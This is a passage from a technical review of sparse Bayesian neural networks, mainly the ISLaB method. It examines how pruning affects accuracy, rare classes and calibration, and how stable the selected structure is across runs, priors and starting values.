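| ISLaB, LRT | 24 (22–28) | 59.6% | 59.5% (58.3–60.4) |
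| ISLaB, FLOW | 24 (20–36) | 58.4% | 58.3% (57.4–59.7) |
| Linear Bayesian model, LRT | 34 (32–38) | 60.3% | 60.4% (60.1–61.1) |
| L1 network | 747 (736–752) | 62.3% | 63.9% (63.2–64.4) |
| Laplace-SpaM | 5,608 (no variation) | 65.8% | 64.7% (62.5–66.2) |
| Horseshoe network | 3,371 (2,203–4,632) | 68.4% | 68.4% (67.5–69.1) |
| Convolutional ISLaB, LRT | not reported | 61.0% | 56.0% (36.7–61.3) |
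| Convolutional ISLaB, FLOW | not reported | 76.8% | 75.1% (67.8–75.7) |

This table omits concrete dropout because its weight count is an expected number, calculated from the learned dropout probabilities. Its accuracy was 64.6% with an expected 10 weights present, but nobody pruned the network to ten weights and tested it.

ISLaB again loses little accuracy in the final cut, but only because the full model was already poor. By the end of training, nearly all the inclusion probabilities must have been so low that the removed weights barely affected the predictions. A small difference between the full and sparse versions therefore doesn't rule out a large loss earlier on.

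The other rows show roughly what ISLaB is missing. The L1 network, also linear, used about 30 times as many weights and was 4 points more accurate. The horseshoe network, which used its hidden layers, gained another 4 or 5 points. Convolutional layers with the FLOW variant added about 7 more. Convolution suits photographs because a smile can appear in slightly different places. The methods also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't fully separate the causes, but having too few weights is evidently only part of the problem.

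The starting values may also be partly to blame. ISLaB began with inclusion probabilities above 0.99 on the digits but between about 0.0003 and 0.0025 on the faces, so the face network was nearly empty at first and had to add weights. Høyheim and colleagues say that such sparse starts often give lighter models with somewhat lower predictive power. They don't report a dense start on the faces, so it isn't clear that the data favor 24 weights.

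Pruning itself can lower accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Høyheim and colleagues took a vision transformer that others had trained on a much larger image collection, kept it fixed, and put an ISLaB network with one hidden layer of 256 nodes on top.

| Model | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with ISLaB, LRT | 90.7% (90.2–90.9) | 92.4% (92.2–92.8) |
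| Vision transformer with ISLaB, FLOW | 95.1% (94.9–95.3) | 75.4% (64.4–81.8) |
| Convolutional ISLaB, LRT | 47.8% (47.5–48.3) | 47.2% (46.6–47.6) |
| Convolutional ISLaB, FLOW | 47.8% (45.0–48.6) | 44.9% (38.9–47.5) |

The cut raised the error rate from 4.9% to 24.6% with the FLOW variant but lowered it from 9.3% to 7.6% with the LRT variant. Høyheim and colleagues don't explain either change. FLOW's loss of accuracy could be a version of the problem with three copies of one input, since a pre-trained transformer may supply many overlapping features. LRT may have improved because the cut removed noise, since the full model keeps drawing weights that are probably unnecessary. Both explanations are guesses that could be checked against the inclusion probabilities.

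The full model's accuracy does not show which sparse model to use. The FLOW variant was clearly more accurate before pruning but much less accurate afterward.

The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 show the opposite pattern. The LRT version lost only 0.6 points when pruned, but 47% accuracy is very low for this dataset. The full model was almost as weak, so sparsity isn't the main reason. It had only three convolutional layers, and Høyheim and colleagues did little tuning. Larger networks can lose 99% of their weights and still classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

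### Where does accuracy collapse?

That last result comes from Khawaja, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *BaCP*, who started with pre-trained image classifiers and removed the smallest weights gradually over 50 passes through the training data. They then trained the remaining weights for another 25. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over three seeds:

| Network | 95% sparse | 99% sparse | 99.9% sparse | 99.95% sparse |
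|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 91.4% | 90.7% | 76.3% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 91.6% | 69.8% | 38.2% |
| VGG-11 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 85.3% | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 91.3% | 91.2% | 84.9% | 78.7% |

Accuracy is almost flat up to 99% sparsity and then falls quickly, especially in the ResNets. ISLaB's digit network is 99.93% sparse, which is within the range where accuracy falls quickly, but percentages are misleading when the networks differ in size. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so even at 99.95% sparsity it keeps over 10,000, more than ten times as many as ISLaB uses for the much easier digits.

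The sparsity at which accuracy collapses also depends on how the weights to remove are chosen. When Khawaja and colleagues ranked weights by their size multiplied by the strength of the signal they carry, ResNet-50's accuracy had already dropped to 82.4% at 99% sparsity. A gradient-based ranking gave 91.0% at 99% sparsity, which was worse than ranking by size alone, but 65.4% at 99.95%, which was much better. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026), a smaller network, ResNet-18, stayed close to its dense accuracy on the same photographs up to 90% sparsity and lost noticeably more at 95%.

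Training settings can also change a sparse network's accuracy by many points. BaCP adds terms to the loss that keep the sparse network's internal signals similar to those of denser versions. With BaCP, ResNet-50's accuracy at 99.95% sparsity rose from 38.2% to about 70%. But Khawaja and colleagues also ran a control that kept BaCP's learning rate and stronger random alterations of the training images but left out the new terms. In networks that pruning had badly damaged, the learning rate and image alterations contributed 6.6 points and the new terms only 0.8. A collapse in accuracy at a given sparsity may therefore result as much from the training as from the number of weights.

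Without retraining, accuracy collapses at much lower sparsity. In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) removed the smallest 70% of weights from a trained ResNet-50 in one step, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.3% to 10.9%, about the level of guessing. Most of the loss came from the network's normalization layers, which rescale signals using averages stored during training. Pruning makes those averages wrong, and recalculating them restored accuracy to 88.6% without changing any weights. At 90% sparsity, the same repair reached only 28.0%, and the paper's more elaborate repair reached 55.6%.

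The loss also depends on the task. After the simple repair, a ResNet-18 pruned to 90% sparsity recovered to 90.0% accuracy on an easier set of ten image classes, compared with 97.3% before pruning, but to only 53.7% on CIFAR-10. *Relative Repairability*, by the same three researchers and a fourth colleague, also reports experiments without retraining, in which the sparsity at which accuracy collapsed depended on the architecture. A VGG-16 was close to collapse at 95% sparsity, while a ResNet-34 held up well until some point beyond that. Khawaja and colleagues found roughly the reverse for related networks with retraining, so it would be unwise to label either family easy to prune.

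Methods that build sparsity into training, as ISLaB does, depend less on later repair. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) measured the highest sparsity at which a network still met a fixed accuracy criterion, with and without a final round of retraining. Without retraining, that sparsity fell by 1 to 3.3 points for most methods that removed nodes during training, and by 8 points for one. It fell by at least 22 points for every method that scored the nodes once and deleted them in a single step. This fits the digit results, where ISLaB needed no repair after its cut, but the transformer with the FLOW variant shows that building sparsity into training doesn't always remove the need for repair.

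Small networks can be pruned less before they lose accuracy. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) pruned regression networks with 10,000 to 200,000 parameters, whose average errors were between about 0.3% and 1.9% before pruning. At 99% sparsity, the error of a deep and narrow network with 10,000 parameters rose by as much as 70 percentage points. Shallow and wide networks were the least sensitive. The suggested reason is that pruning is more likely to remove every connection through a layer with few nodes, which leaves no path from input to output. Light pruning slightly improved the smallest networks, probably because it reduced overfitting.

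Pruning can sharply reduce accuracy even at ordinary sparsity if it disconnects much of a single layer. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. Removing the smallest 80% of weights from every layer lowered its accuracy by 16 points. The first layer kept only 38 of its 192 weights, which left 46% of its 64 filters with no input. Two other networks, pruned to the same number of weights or fewer, did far better, so the total number of remaining weights wasn't the cause. When Biswas left the first layer unpruned and pruned the rest as before, nearly all the accuracy loss disappeared, although overall sparsity fell by less than one point.

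### Which cases bear the loss?

Average accuracy can stay almost level while accuracy on a small group of cases falls sharply. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and a model recognizes 15 of them before pruning and 5 afterwards. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. Høyheim and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so the 330 or so digits that ISLaB gets wrong could be spread evenly across the numerals or be mostly a few numerals and unusual handwriting.

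Overall accuracy hid much of the damage that pruning did to the traffic classifier. Biswas also calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Averaged over the 34 classes, F1 fell from 0.542 to 0.271, and 17 classes got materially worse. The pruned network still flagged attacks as attacks, but it often named the wrong kind and raised twice as many false alarms on harmless traffic.

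Sara Hooker and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2019. As Biswas summarizes their work, pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, but most of the loss was concentrated in a small set of classes and atypical examples. Other researchers have since offered a theoretical account and found that pruning distorts results between classes even when each class has the same number of examples. Much of this literature treats the uneven damage as an unavoidable result of removing capacity.

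Biswas disputes part of that. Protecting the first layer reduced the loss in average F1 from 0.271 to 0.013, and recalculating the stored averages in the damaged network reduced it to 0.039. In this network, most of the harm to particular classes came from a bad pruning rule and was avoidable. Biswas doesn't think this overturns the earlier findings, which came from large image networks whose first layers have thousands of weights and usually stay dense.

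A study of medical images suggests that rare classes are at risk under many different pruning rules. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two image classifiers with four methods, at sparsities up to 95%. They used a dataset of skin lesion photographs and one of chest X-rays, which had 44,625 training images showing no disease and only 88 showing the rarest condition. For each class, they recorded the sparsity at which average precision had fallen by a fifth. Average precision measures how well the model ranks images with a condition above those without it.

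Common classes generally tolerated more pruning than rare ones under all four methods, though the strength of this relationship varied. The method that pruned by a gradient-based score and then trained the network preserved the classes best. Two of the other methods had no retraining, so Khalid and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of training. Test scores for the rarest conditions are also noisy, since one of them has only 55 test images.

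Language models show something similar at much lower sparsity. *As easy as PIE* (2025) found that removing 20–50% of the weights usually reduced average accuracy only slightly, but reduced it much more on the examples where the pruned and unpruned models disagreed. This is partly inevitable, because models can only differ in accuracy on examples where they give different answers. But the unpruned models were also less accurate on these examples than on the rest, which suggests that pruning mostly changes the answers to questions that were already hard.

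Besides rarity, the size of a class's circuit is linked to how much accuracy the class loses. In the vision transformer that Zhang pruned to 90% sparsity and trained further, classes lost an average of 20.1 points of accuracy under one pruning rule. Classes that had needed a larger circuit in the dense network tended to lose more, with rank correlations of about 0.4. The association remained after Zhang accounted for six other factors, including the number of training images and the accuracy before pruning.

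## What does sparsity do to calibration?

A pruned network can lose a lot of accuracy and stay fairly well calibrated if its confidence also falls. When Høyheim and colleagues pruned the FLOW variant of ISLaB on top of a vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 20 percentage points, but the ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) only rose from 0.046 to 0.051. Conversely, a pruned network may give the same answers as before but with less reliable probabilities.

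### Why it could go either way

Overconfidence often comes from overfitting. Once a flexible network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by enlarging its weights, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. With two classes, for example, an output sum of 4 gives a probability of 98.2%, and doubling that sum gives 99.97%. The network still makes mistakes on new cases, so the extra confidence is unjustified. Removing weights can limit this because a smaller network may be unable to fit every training example.

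A strong penalty can instead make the network underconfident. If it shrinks the output sum by a third, from 4 to 2.67, the predicted probability drops from 98.2% to 93.5%, which is too low if the network is right about such cases 98% of the time.

Averaging over structures also makes a Bayesian network's predictions more cautious. If two structures fit the training data equally well, and one gives a new patient a 0.95 probability of a malignant tumor while the other gives 0.35, the full model predicts 0.65. A sparse model with only one structure might predict 0.95. Some averaging remains, though, because Skaaret-Lund and colleagues still average the sparse model's predictions over the possible values of the remaining weights. And if nearly all the inclusion probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the structures disagree little, so keeping only one loses little of the effect of averaging over them.

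Averaging over draws can also make the full model underconfident. A weight with an inclusion probability of 0.1 is present in a tenth of the draws, and thousands of such weights can add enough noise to make the predictions too uncertain. In that case, pruning them should improve calibration.

### Handwritten digits

These are the median results of Høyheim and colleagues on MNIST, over ten runs. Lower is better for both measures.

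| Model | ECE, full | ECE, sparse | NLL, full | NLL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISLaB, FLOW | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.135 | 0.129 |
| ISLaB, LRT | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Convolutional ISLaB, FLOW | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| Convolutional ISLaB, LRT | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Linear Bayesian model, LRT | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.311 | 0.305 |
| L1 network, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
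| L1 network, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.265 | 0.277 |
| L1 network, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.276 | 0.286 |
| L1 network, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.337 | 0.357 |
| Horseshoe network | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Laplace-SpaM | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.068 |

ISLaB's FLOW variant has the lowest sparse ECE of the networks without convolutional layers, but its lead over the lightly penalized L1 network is small. FLOW's ten runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.009, and the L1 network's from 0.007 to 0.009. Strengthening the L1 penalty has a much larger effect, raising that network's sparse ECE from 0.008 at $\lambda = 0.01$ to 0.077 at $\lambda = 1$, probably because the penalty shrinks the surviving weights as well as removing others.

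The same two networks rank in the opposite order on NLL, with 0.055 for the lightly penalized L1 network and 0.129 for ISLaB. This can happen because ECE doesn't measure refinement error. For example, a yes-or-no classifier that is right 97% of the time and always reports 97% confidence has an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.135. One that is right 99% of the time but always reports 98% has a worse ECE, 0.01, but a much better NLL, 0.059, because it has less refinement error. ISLaB makes about twice as many mistakes on the digits as the L1 network, which probably explains most of the difference in NLL. So the abstract's description of ISLaB's calibration on MNIST as "great" is fair, but the L1 network is the better choice for people who want the most informative probabilities and can accept about 12,000 weights instead of 900.

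### Underconfidence on smaller datasets

ISLaB does much worse on the breast cancer and mouse protein data. The table lists each sparse model's median ECE, then its median NLL.

| Sparse model | Breast cancer | Mice proteins | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISLaB, LRT | 0.146, 0.207 | 0.062, 0.185 | 0.023, 0.883 |
| ISLaB, FLOW | 0.155, 0.213 | 0.053, 0.318 | 0.022, 0.898 |
| Linear Bayesian model, LRT | 0.150, 0.204 | 0.033, 0.278 | 0.029, 0.876 |
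| L1 network | 0.226, 0.296 | 0.066, 0.079 | 0.021, 0.828 |
| Horseshoe network | 0.053, 0.123 | 0.005, 0.005 | 0.030, 0.733 |
| Laplace-SpaM | 0.057, 0.156 | 0.096, 0.252 | 0.028, 0.807 |

On the breast cancer data, most of the calibration error must come from underconfidence. ISLaB's LRT variant has an accuracy of about 96.5%, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.035 of its ECE of 0.146. The same reasoning applies to the L1 network.

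ISLaB's prior may partly explain its underconfidence on the breast cancer data. Høyheim and colleagues scaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and gave each weight a prior standard deviation of 1. An output sum of 4 then requires several weights well above 1, and this prior gives a weight of 3 a log density 4.5 nats lower than a weight near zero. On the digits, where the FLOW variant had a prior standard deviation of 10, the difference would be only 0.045 nats. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for the mouse data, where the prior standard deviation was 25 and the LRT variant was still mostly underconfident.

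The sparse LRT variant still ranks the tumors very well. Its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant tumor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, is 0.998, compared with 0.991 for the better-calibrated horseshoe network. Temperature scaling, which divides all the output sums by one constant chosen on held-out data, would therefore probably remove much of the calibration error. Høyheim and colleagues say ISLaB has the advantage of not needing this step, but the breast cancer results suggest that it sometimes does.

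The test sets are too small for fine comparisons. One error among the 57 breast cancer cases changes accuracy by 1.75 percentage points and can change the ECE by up to 0.0175. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every tumor a confidence of about 90% would have an expected ECE of about 0.03 if all the cases fell into one bin, and about 0.07 if they were spread evenly over five. The horseshoe network's ECE of 0.053 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and the difference between ISLaB's two variants is too small to interpret. The gap between ISLaB and the horseshoe network is probably real, since over ten runs each, ISLaB (LRT) ranged from 0.131 to 0.165 and the horseshoe network from 0.039 to 0.093. However, repeated training does little to reduce the noise from a small test set if every run is tested on the same 57 tumors.

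The mouse data have a similar problem because there are only 108 test cases. One case where a model gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 adds 0.085 to the average NLL but at most 0.009 to the ECE. This may be why ISLaB's FLOW variant, which typically makes three mistakes, has a slightly better ECE than the L1 network but an NLL four times as high. The horseshoe network's NLL of 0.005 looks too low, since its median accuracy corresponds to one mistake, and even the mildest mistake would add 0.006 to the NLL.

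On the facial expressions, all the sparse models in the table have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.03, although their accuracies differ by about 10 points. The NLL separates them better and is lowest for the convolutional FLOW version of ISLaB, at 0.688, even though that model's sparse ECE is 0.046. The full concrete dropout model is seriously miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.210 and an NLL of 1.279, which is worse than the 1.099 it would get by giving each of the three expressions a probability of one third.

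For the abalone data, where the prediction is a number, Høyheim and colleagues replace the ECE with the pinball loss, which scores predicted quantiles. ISLaB's LRT variant scores 0.73 both before and after pruning, close to the horseshoe network's 0.72 and better than the matching linear model's 0.80.

### Before and after the cut

For most ISLaB networks without a transformer, the final cut barely changes calibration, and on the digits it even lowers the NLL slightly. The cases where it does matter go in both directions:

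| Model and data | ECE, full | ECE, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-SpaM, mice proteins | 0.000 | 0.096 |
| Convolutional ISLaB, LRT, facial expressions | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Vision transformer with ISLaB, LRT, CIFAR-10 | 0.204 | 0.068 |

Laplace-SpaM's NLL on the mouse data also rose, from 0.000 to 0.252, so removing most of its weights in one step without retraining harmed its predicted probabilities as well as its accuracy. The convolutional network's sparse ECE varied widely, from 0.015 to 0.370 over ten runs.

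The vision transformer with ISLaB's LRT variant became better calibrated when sparsified because its full model was very underconfident. The full model's accuracy was 90.7%, so overconfidence could explain at most 0.093 of its ECE of 0.204. This fits the idea that unnecessary weights were adding noise to its predictions. On the same photographs, the convolutional networks are still better calibrated than the sparse transformer, with ECEs of 0.012 and 0.022, but they are right less than half the time.

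### Other pruned and sparsely trained networks

Lei, Xu and colleagues found in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* (2023) that sparse training made overconfidence worse. They studied RigL, a 2020 method that prunes and regrows connections during training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, the ECE rose with sparsity up to about 95%, while accuracy stayed close to that of the dense network. Beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply, and the ECE fell and then rose again.

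Lei and colleagues suggest that a network at 95% sparsity can still fit complicated patterns, but the missing connections make it hard for training to find good weights. With somewhat fewer weights, the network acts more like a simple model, which is less accurate but better calibrated, and with fewer still, it can hardly learn the data.

In their CIFAR-10 results, whether sparsity improves or worsens calibration depends on the network. As sparsity rose from 80% to 99%, the ECE of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.042 to 0.057, but that of a smaller network, Wide-ResNet-22-2, fell from 0.032 to 0.015. The smaller network's accuracy also fell, by 9 points.

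Averaging over randomly thinned networks can improve calibration. Lei and colleagues propose switching off a small share of the remaining weights, for example 10%, at each training step and averaging several of the resulting networks into one near the end of training. At 99% sparsity, this reduced the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.057 to 0.030 and made it slightly more accurate. Dropout at prediction time, which averages the predictions of many thinned copies, was less reliable. It lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.050 to 0.012 at 95% sparsity but raised the smaller network's from 0.015 to 0.150 at 99%, probably because such a sparse network needs all its remaining weights.

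Removing whole attention layers can also worsen calibration. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports this for the language models Mistral and Llama, and finds that calibration error sometimes fluctuates much more than accuracy does. A small change in the output sums may alter the probability of the chosen answer without changing which answer is chosen.

Such changes matter when people use a confidence threshold to decide which predictions to check. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, set a threshold that sent the 10% least confident predictions of a dense image classifier to human review, then replaced the classifier with a sparse one of similar accuracy. In the closely matched cases where Kim measured this, 7% to 10% of the decisions to accept or review changed. If 8% of decisions change and the review queue stays the same length, 40% of the cases in it are replaced.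 This can happen even if ECE stays the same. Kim cautions that the changes can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

Adjusting the probabilities after pruning solves only part of the problem. No single rescaling can separate two topics again if pruning has left them with almost the same score for every text. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one. A held-out sample determines how large the sets must be to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any pruned network, but a worse network needs larger sets. When RoBERTa, a language model, sorted texts into 14 topics, removing half its weights by magnitude pruning increased the average set from 1.43 to 2.31 labels. A pruning rule that also protected weights with a strong effect on the scores reduced the average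 to 1.88.

### Shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

Good calibration on ordinary test data may not last when the data change, and Høyheim and colleagues didn't test ISLaB on corrupted or shifted data. The evidence from other sparse networks is mixed. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that random sparsity in a network's classifier improved calibration and robustness to corrupted data. Kim found that sparse networks that matched the dense one on clean images were less accurate on corrupted images in several settings. According to Kim's summary of a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, lottery tickets at a suitable sparsity could match or beat dense networks under shift and in their uncertainty estimates, but both uncertainty and performance under some kinds of shift were more sensitive to pruning. The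 guarantee for conformal sets can also fail if new cases differ from the held-out sample. Even without a shift, it holds only on average, so coverage may be much lower for a rare group.

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues simulated data with five classes, trained networks on only ten points per class, and ranked 10,000 new points by confidence. Halfway down the ranking, a network with dropout gave its chosen class a probability of about 95%, while the LRT and FLOW variants of the LBBNN gave about 50%. A dense Bayesian network was only slightly more confident than the LBBNNs, so the lower confidence seems to come mostly from the Bayesian approach rather than from sparsity. These predictions averaged over structures, so they don't show how the sparse model would behave. In a further test over a wider range of inputs, the Bayesian predictions were almost certain in some regions far from the training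 data. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues could flag those regions only by looking at the unusually large output sums behind the probabilities.

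## Would another run, prior or algorithm keep the same structure?

An inclusion probability is meant to measure how strongly the data support a weight, but its estimated value also depends on the prior, the initial values used in training, and how well the approximation matches the posterior. If a modest change in any of these would produce a different structure, the structure is a less reliable guide to what the data support than its precise-looking probabilities make it seem.

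### Starting full or starting empty

Høyheim and colleagues compare the choice of starting inclusion probabilities to two old ways of picking variables for a regression. An LBBNN whose probabilities start near 1 behaves roughly like backward selection, which begins with every variable and removes the least useful ones. One whose probabilities start near 0 behaves roughly like forward selection, which begins with no variables and adds the most useful ones.

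Starting with a nearly empty network should make hidden layers especially hard to use. A path through one hidden node has two weights, one from the input to the node and one from the node to the output. In the LRT variant, a weight's average effect is its mean times its inclusion probability, so the gradient for the first weight's inclusion probability is multiplied by the second weight's inclusion probability. If both start at 0.001, training gets almost no signal to raise either one until the other has risen. A direct connection from input to output has only one weight and avoids this problem, so sparse starts probably favor linear networks.

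Høyheim and colleagues trained networks on the abalone data, varying only the range of starting inclusion probabilities, from 0.001–0.01 up to 0.99–0.999. With the LRT variant, higher starting probabilities gave larger final networks and better predictions. The FLOW variant showed no clear pattern. Its largest network came from the lowest range, the next range up gave a much smaller one, and the best predictions came from starting probabilities between 0.5 and 0.75.

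Each range had only one trained network, so some of this may be chance. In the main abalone experiment, where only the random seed changed, the FLOW networks had between 6 and 20 weights. The LRT trend is easier to believe because it runs in one direction.

The starting point can affect the result because training doesn't always find the best available approximation. Every start has the same objective, so one remedy is to train from several and keep the run with the highest ELBO. Høyheim and colleagues suggest a more ambitious remedy, an optimizer that jumps between distant solutions, as some Markov chain Monte Carlo methods do.

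### How much does the prior decide?

Høyheim and colleagues used different priors and starting values for each dataset. These are their settings for the LRT variant of ISLaB:

| Data | Prior inclusion probability | Prior standard deviation | Starting probability, from inputs | Starting probability, from hidden nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.993 | below 0.001 |
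| Simulated, curved | 0.01 | 30 | 0.993 | 0.007–0.018 |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.993 | below 0.007 |
| Abalone | 0.25 | 25 | 0.993 | below 0.02 |
| Mouse proteins | 0.05 | 25 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 15 | 0.993 or more | 0.993 or more |
| Facial expressions | 0.05 | 30 | 0.0003–0.0025 | 0.0003–0.0025 |

The prior inclusion probabilities span a wide range. Raising the prior from 0.001 to 0.25 adds 5.8 to every weight's log-odds of inclusion, if everything else stays fixed. A weight at the cutoff of one half under the first prior would have an inclusion probability of 0.997 under the second.

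The settings also complicate comparisons between variants. On the curved problem, FLOW typically kept 70.5 weights and LRT kept 45. But FLOW had a prior inclusion probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and its connections from hidden nodes started with inclusion probabilities above 0.98 instead of near 0.01. Either difference, rather than the flows, could explain why FLOW kept more weights.

A better approximation of the posterior wouldn't remove the prior's influence. Arnstad and colleagues used samplers that approach the exact posterior if they run long enough, and varied the prior inclusion probability from 0.01 to 0.9 on the Boston Housing data. In networks with 752 and 5,852 parameters, the share of weights at zero closely followed the share that the prior implied. They conclude that the prior inclusion probability largely determines how sparse the model becomes.

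On three other datasets, the data had more influence on how many weights were kept, at least in the smaller network. On the energy data, a prior inclusion probability of 0.1 implies keeping 10% of the weights, but the samplers kept 38% to 49%. The larger network stayed close to the prior on all four datasets. That makes sense if the data can inform only a limited number of weights, because the rest keep their prior inclusion probability.

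### Two drawings of one function

Some disagreement between runs means nothing, because hidden nodes in the same layer are interchangeable. Suppose a network with two hidden nodes has learned

$$y = 2\tanh(x_1) + 3\tanh(x_2)$$

In run A, $x_1$ goes through node $h_1$ and $x_2$ through $h_2$. In run B it is the other way round. If these are the only two arrangements that fit the data, and the prior treats the nodes alike, the inclusion probabilities are as follows:

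| | Run A | Run B | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ reaches the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ reaches the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the first-layer weights are compared one by one, the runs differ on all four, although every prediction is identical. Under the exact posterior, the median probability model would drop all four.

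Even the sign of a hidden weight can be arbitrary. With tanh, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a node, including its bias, leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the nodes within a hidden layer also leaves the output unchanged. The network for the simulated data has four hidden layers of 20 nodes, so it has $(20!)^4$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{73}$, equivalent orderings.

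Comparisons between runs should therefore use quantities that don't depend on the order of the nodes, such as whether an input reaches the output, at what depth it enters, and how many weights remain. One can also draw many structures from a single LBBNN and count how often each input has an active path. Hubin and Storvik wrote in 2023 that they aimed for interpretable inference only in the special case where the model is a regression. They thought direct connections to the output might make it feasible in other networks.

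### What do ten runs agree on?

Høyheim and colleagues trained every model with ten seeds. On the simulated problem with curved relationships and uncorrelated inputs, these are the ranges over the ten runs:

| Model | Weights kept | Maximum depth | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISLaB, LRT | 25–74 | 3–4 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every run |
| ISLaB, FLOW | 18–109 | 3–5 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every run |
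| L1 network | 16–40 | 3 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every run |

The number of weights varied threefold with LRT and sixfold with FLOW, which reordering nodes can't explain. But the accuracy of the sparse ISLaB networks stayed between 99.7% and 99.9%, so the runs had evidently found quite different ways to compute almost the same function from the same two inputs. A reader could trust the list of inputs but shouldn't attach much meaning to a particular hidden node or the exact number of layers.

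This is an easy test, with 64,000 training cases and only four inputs, two of them irrelevant. Runs can also disagree about which inputs to keep when the inputs are strongly correlated. For example, a linear Bayesian model kept $x_1$ in five runs and a near-copy of it in the other five.

For the real datasets, Høyheim and colleagues report the number of weights kept but not how often each input was kept. The LRT networks kept between 3 and 6 weights for breast cancer and between 134 and 145 for the mouse proteins, but runs with similar counts may have kept different inputs. The breast cancer networks are linear with one output, so each weight corresponds to one of 30 inputs. Two runs that each kept four inputs at random would share about half an input on average (4 × 4 / 30 ≈ 0.53), so sharing three would be well above chance. On the abalone data, most FLOW runs produced a network with a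 hidden layer, but at least one produced a linear model.

There is less evidence about ordinary pruning. The hard concrete gates that Yamada and colleagues tested selected noticeably different pixels from one random start to another, with little change in accuracy. Lottery tickets probably vary too, at least in their hidden weights, because the surviving pattern suits one particular set of starting values.

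Nobody has proved that ISLaB's selection converges either. Høyheim and colleagues leave for future work the question of under what conditions active paths converge to a stable subset of weights.

### Why an independent approximation picks one structure

Suppose fitting the data requires one of two weights but not both, and the data don't favor either weight. The exact posterior might give a probability of 0.49 to each structure that keeps a single weight, and 0.01 each to the structure that keeps both and the one that keeps neither. Each weight then has an inclusion probability of 0.5.

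An approximation with independent on/off variables can match these two numbers, but only by giving all four structures a probability of 0.25. Half of its draws would then be structures that the data practically rule out. The KL divergence penalizes such draws heavily:

| Approximate inclusion probabilities | KL divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 0.976 and 0.024 | 0.67 |

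The second row is the best an independent approximation can do. Its mirror image, 0.024 and 0.976, is equally good, so the starting values and the random seed determine which one training finds. The drawing would show one weight with an inclusion probability of 0.98, although the true value is 0.5.

This does no harm if the two weights belong to interchangeable hidden nodes, but if they come from two different inputs, the approximation hides uncertainty about which input matters. The value 0.98 does not distinguish the two cases. Training several times can reveal the problem because some runs should settle on the other input, unless every run starts with a bias toward the same one.

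### Checking against a sampler

The obvious test is to compare an LBBNN with a method that doesn't assume independence. Arnstad and colleagues came close to this in October 2026 with two "sticky" samplers. The simpler one, the sticky ZigZag, moves through possible settings of the weights in continuous time:

1. Every weight moves up or down at constant speed.
2. While a weight moves toward less probable values, it may reverse direction at a random moment. The steeper the fall in log posterior density along its path, the sooner it tends to reverse.
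3. When a weight reaches zero, it stops there for a random time, and the others keep moving.
4. It then continues in the direction it was going.

The share of time a weight spends at zero estimates its probability of being absent, without requiring a threshold. If the weight stays at zero for 700 out of 1,000 units of time, its estimated inclusion probability is 0.3.

The length of the stops comes from the prior. With a prior inclusion probability of $\psi$ and a slab whose density at zero is $p(0)$, the average stop at unit speed lasts

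$$\frac{1-\psi}{\psi\,p(0)}$$

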